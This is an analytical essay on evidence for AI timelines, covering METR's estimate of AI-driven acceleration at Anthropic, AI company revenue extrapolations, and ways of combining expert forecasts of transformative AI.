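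An argument by elimination is only as good as its list of alternatives, which readers can't check here. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers disagreed about them.

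Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd considered in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* whether AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, but he thought other causes of the apparent acceleration were more plausible. He noted, for example, that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested a model about five times as large. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* attributes an earlier speed-up to reasoning models, but they can't easily explain a change in October 2025, because METR's baseline period already includes their arrival.

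### What a doubling implies about researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive, for reasons Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra first separates algorithms from compute. 80,000 Hours uses a figure of twelvefold yearly growth in effective compute, so doubling the pace means growing 144-fold in a year. If compute still grows only fourfold, algorithms have to improve 36-fold instead of threefold, which is about 3.3 times their old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own assumptions give a factor of 2.5 to 3, which she rounds to between 2 and 3.

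The second step separates researchers' labour from the chips they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

research output = √(labour × experiment compute).

With the same experiment compute, doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, which gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9.

Her last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She guesses that after several months of this, the necessary uplift rises to about 10, which she compares to a researcher getting ten days of work done in one day.

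The tenfold figure is the most striking consequence of METR's estimate and also a reason to question it. If chips limited research as severely as in the harsher example in the last section, unlimited labour could only double research output, so extra labour alone could never make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. Either chips constrain research less than that, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. Someone who has watched AI agents fail at ordinary research tasks may find the second easier to believe.

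Cotra says the figure is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's employees report. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as normal, twice what employees had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, so the agreement between the two numbers should count for little. People answered with little effort, and a person who works faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

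### Why Anthropic's own figures were lower

Anthropic wrote in its August public risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. Three differences explain much of the apparent conflict with METR.

The estimates differ first in date. Anthropic's August statement concerned the models it had in mid-July, while METR's estimate runs to the end of October. In between, according to Mowshowitz, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. Each later estimate included newer models and was higher than the one before.

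METR and Anthropic also measure different quantities. METR's factor of 2 covers all causes, so if AI supplied 80% of the extra progress, its own contribution was a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's total pace could therefore have doubled even if the company was right that AI alone had not doubled it.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, meeting it requires that overall progress run, or be expected to run, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that automation be a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already met both conditions. In early November, the company wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The choice of baseline could decide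 whether it has. If the fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than the average METR used, an acceleration of 1.9 times shrinks to about 1.6.

These differences don't account for everything, because Anthropic's private version of the August report was less confident than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely to be lower. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

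Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate how much of its research AI does. It was preparing what could be the largest stock-market flotation ever, and fast progress appeals to investors. But crossing the threshold commits it to expensive security and monitoring. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing competitors how to go faster. That is a sensible reason, but it could also justify withholding evidence that Anthropic found embarrassing.

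METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it uses the company's models for free and depends on the company for access. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that, for this reason, critics doubt METR can act as a check. METR's record suggests some independence. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and that the staff survey Anthropic had relied on was too small and badly framed to show much. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team also hadn't expected to find a large acceleration, so it was not confirming its own forecast.

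### What the companies measure themselves

AI companies publish several measures of automation, but none directly measures how much automation speeds up progress. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to assign the ratings.

If Claude did that 26% of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For researchers to be ten times as productive, as in Cotra's estimate, AI would also have to make them more than seven times as fast at the other 74%. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. Research could therefore speed up a lot while AI does only a small share of it autonomously, and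 a rise in that share wouldn't prove a large speed-up.

By November, Todd had extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His forecast depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches it in early 2027. If the last tasks are much harder than the first, neither curve will be right.

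Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it doesn't account for the quality of the code.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. OpenAI chose the definition and made the measurements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* notes that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. Ramez Naam reads the company's data as showing that agents have barely improved at finishing research tasks reliably, which is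 hard to reconcile with an acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic. But METR's finding was about a different company, and agents that succeed half the time can still save a lot of work for a researcher who can quickly tell which results are good.

### Trials and tests by outsiders

A randomised trial avoids most of the problems with self-reports. METR recruits experienced programmers, lists the tasks they plan to do, and decides at random whether they may use AI on each one. Comparing how long tasks take with and without AI shows how much it helps. In the first trial, with models from early 2025, AI slowed the programmers down.

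METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools. By February 2026, it had concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because a growing number of programmers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (METR 2026). METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who applied. Some participants now ran several agents at once, so the time spent on a single task could not be measured reliably.

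The refusals probably make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would save her a quarter of her time, but if she withholds the five tasks it speeds up, the trial will show no saving. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the newer models materially speed programmers up, and that the true gain was probably larger than the raw data showed.

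METR then resorted to a survey, published in May (METR 2026). The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and 3 times as fast. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and forecast a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. METR expected the speed figures to overstate the gain in value, and saw tentative reasons to think that all the answers were too high. Even taken at face value, they are far below Anthropic's figure of 12, although Anthropic's staff were using a better model several months later.

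Few outsiders have tested whether AI can do research from start to finish. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly. Two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic's internal models have improved since. But the results fit METR's finding in November that none of the AI-designed evaluations it collected was useful, and its finding at Anthropic that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

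So the independent tests and the acceleration estimate may both be right. An engineer who hands all her coding to an agent but still makes the decisions can work much faster, even if the same agent would produce a worthless paper alone. But the tests are evidence against the next step, in which the company no longer needs her.

### The forecast of 2027

In their November update, five days after METR published, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project worked out that METR's findings implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. They put this five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*, after their own forecasts had slipped to later dates.

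The uncertainty in METR's two figures carries through to the result. The table shows AI's contribution for different totals and shares.

| Total acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

Mowshowitz says Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That is at the bottom of METR's range, so the report doesn't quite rule it out.

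All the group's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of one before 2029. The forecasters put the chance of TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, at between 35% and 65% before 2028. They reached these forecasts by comparing several methods.

| Method | Date for SAR |
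|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in researchers' productivity exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its tasks are | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | 2027 |
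| Keep only the runs of the group's own model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the methods share evidence. Several use METR's estimate, and the second and third use self-reports and Anthropic's ratings of its own work. Davidson's model assumes that a software feedback loop accelerates, which his earlier work estimated to be about 50% likely. But the methods differ in what they leave out. Most of the simple extrapolations assume that automation brings no further speed-up, so their dates may be too late. The exponential extension of self-reports gives the latest date even though employees probably exaggerate their gains.

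The earliest date, February 2027, was three months away when the group published it. That date moves later if the runs must also match an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, because most of the runs that reach 1.7 take less than six months to get there from 1.2.

The group's own model had not predicted any of this. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, there was less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues call their attempts to explain the error highly preliminary. The February date comes from the small minority of the model's runs that happened to match the new evidence, even though that evidence had just contradicted the model.

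Someone who trusted the August model should have been slower to accept METR's number. Suppose METR had a 90% chance of reporting about 1.7 if the true figure were at least that high, and a 10% chance if it were lower. Starting from 4%, the chance that the true figure is at least 1.7 then rises only to 27%. Raising it above 50% takes evidence more than 24 times as likely if the true figure is at least 1.7 as if it is lower. The forecasters could still be right to move further, since nobody should trust a forecasting model completely, and the evidence METR saw may be that strong. But Anthropic redacted most of that evidence. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic of rapid self-improvement who wrote that the report "is missing too much", and Cotra agrees that the debate most urgently needs more concrete evidence.

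METR saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of new algorithms would stop progress within twelve months, but it isn't confident, because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the assessment. For SAR in 2027, AI would also have to learn to choose research directions as well as the best people do, and the public evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that it helps people work faster. Anthropic has promised a report analyzing its own speed. A better test would be for METR to repeat the measurement in spring 2027. If AI's contribution has grown well beyond 1.7 by then, the forecasts for 2027 will look much stronger. If it has stayed the same, the feedback loop is weaker than the forecasters assume.

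## Extrapolating AI revenue and adoption

The public can't see most of the evidence behind METR's estimate for Anthropic. Revenue is easier to check, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Extrapolating revenue growth also gives a rough date for transformative AI without relying on benchmarks or AI companies' ratings of their own work.

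80,000 Hours calls revenue the hardest benchmark to game, since companies won't pay for AI unless it brings them real gains. Training a model on problems that resemble a test's can raise its score without persuading customers to renew their contracts. Revenue also reflects performance on long, vaguely defined jobs that no test covers. In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (May 2026), Stefan Schubert adds that warnings about hype apply more to share prices and investment than to spending on tools people use every day.

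### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI companies usually quote a run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. A company that earns $4 billion in a month has a run rate of $48 billion. OpenAI adds the yearly value of its active subscriptions to a projection of recent usage, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

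| | Amount | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue for July–September 2026 | $17 billion (a rate of $68 billion a year) | Anthropic, in its stock-market filing |
| OpenAI, revenue for July–September 2026 | $10 billion (a rate of $40 billion a year) | an unnamed source |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of September | close to $50 billion | its chief financial officer, in an interview |
| OpenAI, run rate at the end of November | $50 billion | unnamed sources |

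The Anthropic figure comes from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and OpenAI's quarterly figure comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

Revenue figures from unnamed sources can be far off. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from 29 September, put OpenAI's run rate at nearly $70 billion, about 40% above the figure its finance chief later gave for the end of that month. Anthropic's run rates look more reliable. Fortune (2026) gave $47 billion for May, close to the $46 billion a year implied by the $11.6 billion Anthropic booked from April to June.

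The two companies also count revenue differently. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their cloud services, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* (Alba, Torrence and Day, 2026) reports that these fees added $2.7 billion to Anthropic's costs in the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore seems to book the full price as revenue and the fee as an expense. If it subtracted the fees from revenue instead, its revenue for the half-year would have been about a sixth lower.

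Epoch AI (2026) adds up the two companies' run rates from company disclosures and media reports. The total was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August 2026. Growth rose from 3.1-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025, and to an annualized 7.5-fold in the first part of 2026. 80,000 Hours, which counts up to the end of September, gives 5.5-fold for 2026.

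### From $100 billion to $10 trillion

80,000 Hours treats $10 trillion a year as the revenue of a system close to AGI. The table starts from a total of $100 billion a year at the beginning of October 2026. If revenue grows *g*-fold each year, the hundredfold increase to $10 trillion takes log(100) / log(*g*) years.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
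| 7.5-fold | Epoch AI, January to August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2029 |
| 5.5-fold | 80,000 Hours, January to September 2026 | February 2028 | June 2029 |
| 3-fold | roughly the slowest recent year, 2024 | November 2028 | December 2030 |
| 2-fold | illustration of a slowdown | January 2030 | May 2033 |

AI revenue would grow a hundredfold in 2.7 years at 5.5-fold annual growth (80,000 Hours gives 2.5 years) and in 4.2 years at threefold annual growth. The starting level matters little, because counting only half of today's revenue as evidence would delay these dates by about five months at the faster rate and eight months at the slower one.

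Holding the growth rate constant is a much bolder assumption. In the discussion below Schubert's essay, a commenter called JoshYou quotes a rule that the growth rates of fast-growing software companies tend to drop by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Suppose AI revenue starts out growing 5.5-fold a year, or 450%, and the growth rate drops by a third with each doubling. Growth falls to 300% at $200 billion, 200% at $400 billion and about 40% by $6.4 trillion, and revenue reaches $10 trillion in early 2033. If the growth rate halves with each doubling instead, revenue reaches $10 trillion in late 2044.

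So far the AI companies have grown much faster than this rule implies. Under even its gentler version, their growth would have fallen from 210% in 2024 to about 44% by the time their revenue reached $30 billion. Instead, their revenue more than tripled from that level in under eight months. Epoch AI nevertheless called extrapolation an aggressive way to forecast revenue, because growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger.

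There are now signs that revenue growth is slowing. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Over a year, the second-quarter rate would multiply revenue about 35-fold and the third-quarter rate about 4.7-fold. Nolan reports that lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters, but without them third-quarter growth would still have been only about 52%. If the unnamed sources are right, OpenAI's run rate didn't grow in October and November and ended nearly 20% below the company's internal target.

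Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter after a slowdown, which he attributes partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to competitors'. Todd had forecast revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026. Most of his forecasts proved too low, but he thinks this one may be too high.

### Why $10 trillion

80,000 Hours describes its $10 trillion threshold as an order-of-magnitude guess. It considers $100 trillion too high, because that would nearly match world output, and $1 trillion too low. Ten trillion dollars is just under 10% of world output, while white-collar wages make up about 25%.

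Customers would spend $10 trillion on AI only if it were worth at least that much to them, which is about 40% of all white-collar wages. It would have to be worth more for them to come out ahead. A tool that only helped people draft emails and reports couldn't plausibly be worth that much, so the threshold is reasonable.

Revenue could understate AI's abilities, though. Employers take time to adopt new systems, so the ability would exist before the revenue did. 80,000 Hours expects that the first system to earn $10 trillion would earn several times more once it was fully deployed. Competition could also push prices down so far that AI replaced $25 trillion of labour but earned $10 trillion or less.

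The threshold also makes the forecast partly circular. If only near-general AI can earn $10 trillion, anyone who projects that revenue for 2029 is assuming that near-general AI will exist by about then. The first $100 billion in revenue supports that assumption only if whatever produced it can also produce the next hundredfold increase.

### The burden of proof

Schubert argues that the burden of proof now falls on people who predict a slowdown in AI revenue growth, because very long timelines require that growth to slow dramatically. For years, people dismissed short timelines as guesswork, and he thinks that was fair when the best available estimates relied on comparisons between computers and the human brain. Extrapolating revenue requires much less theory. He doesn't rule out a slowdown, but he thinks sceptics can no longer treat their view as the cautious default.

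Schubert also has to explain why many experts disagree. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, economists expected economic growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050 even if AI had outperformed top humans in research, coding and leadership by 2030. He suspects that the respondents hadn't fully absorbed the scenario and had thought little about the question.

Yarrow Bouchard, replying to him on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a trend is not evidence about the future without an explanation of its cause. A car that kept accelerating at its present rate would eventually pass the speed of light, but we know it won't because we know what limits cars. Many software companies have had a few years of growth that would have made them bigger than the world economy if it had continued. Bouchard adds that professional investors have seen the same revenue figures, and that only a small minority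 of them expect AGI soon.

An extrapolation of AI revenue should explain what drives the growth. One plausible cause is that customers pay for new models when these are clearly better than the old ones. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, and people familiar with the company blame the lacklustre debut of GPT-6.2 for the stall that followed.

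This answer weakens Schubert's argument. If better models drive revenue, revenue will keep multiplying only while models keep improving, so a forecaster who already counts benchmark trends can't treat revenue as a separate reason to expect continued progress. Revenue does add evidence that people find the improvements useful. Schubert's argument still supports the modest conclusion that sceptics should explain why growth will stop. Growth ordinarily slows with size, which is a reasonable start on an explanation and is enough to move the projected date for $10 trillion in revenue from 2029 to the 2030s.

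### More spending by the same customers

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies nearly 1.2 billion weekly users, about a seventh of the world's population, so that number can't grow another tenfold.

Most of Anthropic's recent growth has come from existing customers spending more. In September 2026 they were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), while total revenue had grown about twelvefold. The number of customers that had paid at least $100,000 over twelve months rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900, and many of them were presumably already customers a year earlier but spent less.

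If every weekly user of ChatGPT started paying, the number of paying customers would rise about twelvefold. Even then, subscription revenue would grow a hundredfold only if each customer paid more than eight times as much as subscribers pay today. Few people would pay that much for a better assistant, but employers may well pay it if AI starts to replace employees.

AI use at work has grown more slowly than AI revenue. People did 5.7% of work tasks with AI's help at the end of 2025, and Todd thinks his forecast of 12% by 2027 could still be on track. That share would roughly double over a period in which OpenAI and Anthropic have already more than tripled their combined revenue.

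AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far, but this is weak evidence about whether it is worth what customers pay, because $100 billion of spending on AI is only about 0.1% of world output. Even if buyers gained five times what they paid, the gain would be about 0.5% of world output, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary year-to-year changes.

Companies often buy a new technology years before they learn to profit from it, so AI revenue can grow fast for a while even if customers aren't yet seeing real gains. A company that sees no profit from AI after several years will probably spend less on it, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has committed to spend $895 billion, mostly on computing, about 13 times its current annual revenue.

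### Circular deals and investors' money

Critics also suspect that AI companies are passing the same money around. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has promised to spend $110 billion on Amazon's services through 2036. These deals make some demand circular, but mainly the demand for Amazon's data centres. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through the three cloud companies, but most of that money came from their customers. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reports that no single customer supplied more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue from January to September, and the largest five supplied about a quarter.

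Demand could still depend on investors in less visible ways. Some customers are start-ups that pay for AI with venture capital. Others are rival developers who buy a model's outputs to train their own models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) notes that Anthropic hasn't said how much revenue it gets from such sales. Both kinds of spending would shrink if investors lost confidence.

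Investors also subsidise customers directly when a company sells at a loss. OpenAI lost $10.9 billion from operations on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, so it spent about twice what it earned, though part of that went on developing future models. Anthropic came close to breaking even, with a loss of $567 million after $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Its customers, at least, are paying roughly what their AI costs.

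### Whether narrow products fit the same curve

Even if all the revenue is real, it may come from products that never lead to AGI. Bouchard asks, "Can narrow AI not make a lot of money?" According to The Decoder, Anthropic passed OpenAI largely because of its coding tools, and AI can check its results more easily in coding than in most other work. JoshYou argues that this year's growth already rules out the narrower possibility that language models are just the next internet or smartphone, each of which brought its leading companies about $1 trillion a year.

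Present revenue is too low to settle that. Suppose AI revenue follows an S-shaped curve that starts by growing 5.5-fold a year and levels off at $1 trillion. It would still be growing 4.6-fold a year at $100 billion, and 2.3-fold at $500 billion. The gap between 5.5 and 4.6 is far smaller than the change in Anthropic's growth between the second and third quarters of 2026, so nobody could yet distinguish this curve from one that continues to $10 trillion. The difference would become clear only at several hundred billion dollars, which revenue would reach in late 2027 or 2028 at recent growth rates. Revenue broken down by type of work could distinguish the two curves sooner, since in a narrow boom coding revenue would grow fast and other revenue slowly.

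## Probability within a decade under broad uncertainty

It probably won't be clear from revenue until late 2027 or 2028 whether AI is heading for $1 trillion or $10 trillion a year. The other arguments are also inconclusive, because someone can accept the measured trends and still doubt that they will last or lead to transformative AI. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that such a person should still take seriously the chance that it arrives within a decade. He thinks the evidence can't settle the date, so forecasts should spread probability over everything from a few years to many decades.

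### Ord's argument

Ord starts from the disagreement among well-informed people. Anyone who insists on a narrow range of years must think that equally capable people with other ranges are almost certainly wrong. But when two equally good judges disagree, each has only an even chance of being the more accurate one. The forecasters also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all their evidence.

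Individual forecasters are also unsure. In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil each estimated when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves were lopsided in the same way and overlapped a good deal. In Epoch AI's collection of leading estimates from that year, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each made up about half of the total variation across all their questions. Variances add, so a distribution that pools the experts has about twice the variance of a typical expert's own, which makes it about 1.4 times as wide. Someone who trusts the panel as a whole but adopts one member's forecast is therefore too confident. Most of the questions were not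 about AGI, so the split could be different for AGI questions.

Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals clashed with ours. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. He gives about a one in five chance that such AI arrives in the next five years. In a later interview with Wiblin, his median was still 2038, but he couldn't rule out its arrival in the next nine months.

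He warns that wide uncertainty doesn't let people pick whichever date suits them. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't plan as if it won't erupt, even though it probably won't.

### What forecasters give to the years before 2037

Forecasters rarely publish a probability for the end of 2036, and they have different events in mind.

For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in April and May when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a system that is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100. If it does happen, the experts' chances were 25% by 2039, 50%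 by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20%, 40% and 60%.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expect AGI much sooner. In late October 2026, they gave the first general AI system a 25% chance of arriving by March 2028, 50% by November 2030 and 75% by October 2036. Manifold's betting market, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, uses the same wording. To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test, with text, images and audio, against judges who ask probing questions, and meet three other conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers this definition both too strict, because robotics lags behind, and too lenient, because it leaves out long projects and new scientific ideas.

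Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, reports a 10% chance that machines will beat people at every task by 2027, rising to 25% in the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. Its estimate for the automation of all occupations doesn't reach 10% until 2037.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours gives his fast and medium scenarios a combined probability of 70%. Erdil's median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

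In the table, "about" marks an interpolation between published points. Erdil's figure comes from stretching Ord's curve to fit the later median. Kokotajlo's figure predates his November revision.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 76% |
| Metaculus | One system passes the Turing test and three other tests | 75% |
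| Todd | AI has transformative effects, with no major pause | 70% (before 2036) |
| Ord | AI could take over and doubles the pace of progress | about 45% |
| AI academics, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | about 30% |
| Erdil | AI can do all remote work | about 30% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | about 15% |
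| AI academics, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation | just under 10% |

These forecasts differ widely, but almost all of them would once have counted as short timelines. Toner (2025) argued in *Rising Tide* that human-level AI in the 2030s, now considered a "long" timeline, should be a startling prospect. She recalls a 2016 article that took 8,500 words to justify a chance of more than 10% by 2036. Most of the forecasts in the table are now well above that.

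One commenter replied that the change had happened only in technology circles. Two months earlier, a room of computational physicists had laughed when asked whether AI could soon replace them. This is a fair reason to consider who makes forecasts, though the physicists may have known as little about AI as the forecasters know about physics.

### A mixture of three views

Someone who can't decide between these forecasts can give each a weight and take the weighted average:

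P(T ≤ t) = w₁P₁(T ≤ t) + w₂P₂(T ≤ t) + w₃P₃(T ≤ t)

where T is the year of arrival, P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the three forecasts, and the weights add up to 1. The example uses Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast as the short view, Ord's as the middle view and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts as the long view.

| | By the end of 2036 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Short view alone | 76% | about 88% |
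| Middle view alone | 45% | about 67% |
| Long view alone | 15% | 40% |
| Equal weights | 45% | 65% |
| 50% short, 30% middle, 20% long | 55% | 72% |
| 20% short, 30% middle, 50% long | 36% | 58% |
| 10% short, 10% middle, 80% long | 24% | 48% |

With equal weights on each view, transformative AI has a 45% chance of arriving within the decade and a 35% chance of arriving after 2050. The chance of arrival within the decade falls below 20% only if the long-timelines view gets nearly 90% of the weight, with the rest split evenly among the other views.

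New evidence for the short view has a modest effect on the mixture. Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If this raised the short view's figure from 76% to 90%, the equal mixture would rise only from 45% to 50%. The choice of weights matters more, and Ord's argument doesn't determine them.

### Uncertainty alone gives a low number

The mixture's probability is high because two of the three forecasters think the near term is especially likely. Uncertainty alone doesn't make the near term especially likely. Someone who knows only that transformative AI will arrive within a century, and considers every year equally likely, would assign the next decade a 10% probability, or about 3% if the range were 300 years.

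The chance within a decade also depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. Ord puts 80% of the probability between 3 and 100 years from now. If every year in that range were equally likely, the chance by the end of 2036 would be about 16%. If every doubling of the waiting time were equally likely, so that the period from 3 to 6 years had the same chance as the period from 30 to 60, it would be about 39%. Ord's actual curve gives about 45%, so two people could agree on the interval and still differ by nearly 30 percentage points about the next decade.

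The doubling rule would have performed poorly in the past, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. Suppose AI researchers had applied it once a decade from 1956, around when the field began, with the same 3-to-100-year range. Each time, they would have given transformative AI roughly a 39% chance of arriving within the next decade, and it did not arrive in any of the seven decades. If 39% had been the correct probability each time, the chance of seven decades without it would have been about 3%.

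Assigning a high probability to this decade therefore requires evidence that it differs from earlier ones. The best candidates are the fast growth in computing power and researchers, which will probably slow around 2030, and the abilities that models have gained since 2022. Someone who finds none of this persuasive can still allow for being wrong. Giving Kokotajlo's view a 20% chance of being right, and otherwise treating every year of the next century as equally likely, produces about 23% for the decade, while giving it 10% produces about 17%. Both results are lower than the equal mixture's 45%, but they require much less agreement with the forecasters.

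### Different events

The mixture averages forecasts of different things, which could push the result either way. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's effects would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and 11% to the level above it, comparable to the rise of humans. Together these give a 35% chance of effects at least as large as agriculture's by 2040, while the same panel's forecast implies only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

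Part of this gap may come from comparing an average with a median, since a few very high answers raise an average. But transformative AI means changes on the scale of the industrial revolution, so the question about effects is arguably the better match. Using it as the long view would raise that view's probability of transformative AI by the end of 2036 to about 25%, and the equal mixture's to about 49%.

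Another difference makes the forecasts look too early. Kokotajlo and Metaculus forecast what a system can do, and its effects may take longer. Ord told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might resemble an exceptionally bright graduate who still has to learn the job, which he thought could take anywhere from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. If the lag is often long, a forecast of abilities by 2036 is a poor guide to the economy of 2036.

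Better definitions would not remove all the disagreement. In a 2022 survey, superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI, as Metaculus defines it, by about 2048. A year later, Samotsvety, another group of successful forecasters, used the same definition and gave about 28% by 2030. ChatGPT's release between the two surveys explains some of the difference, but Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely.

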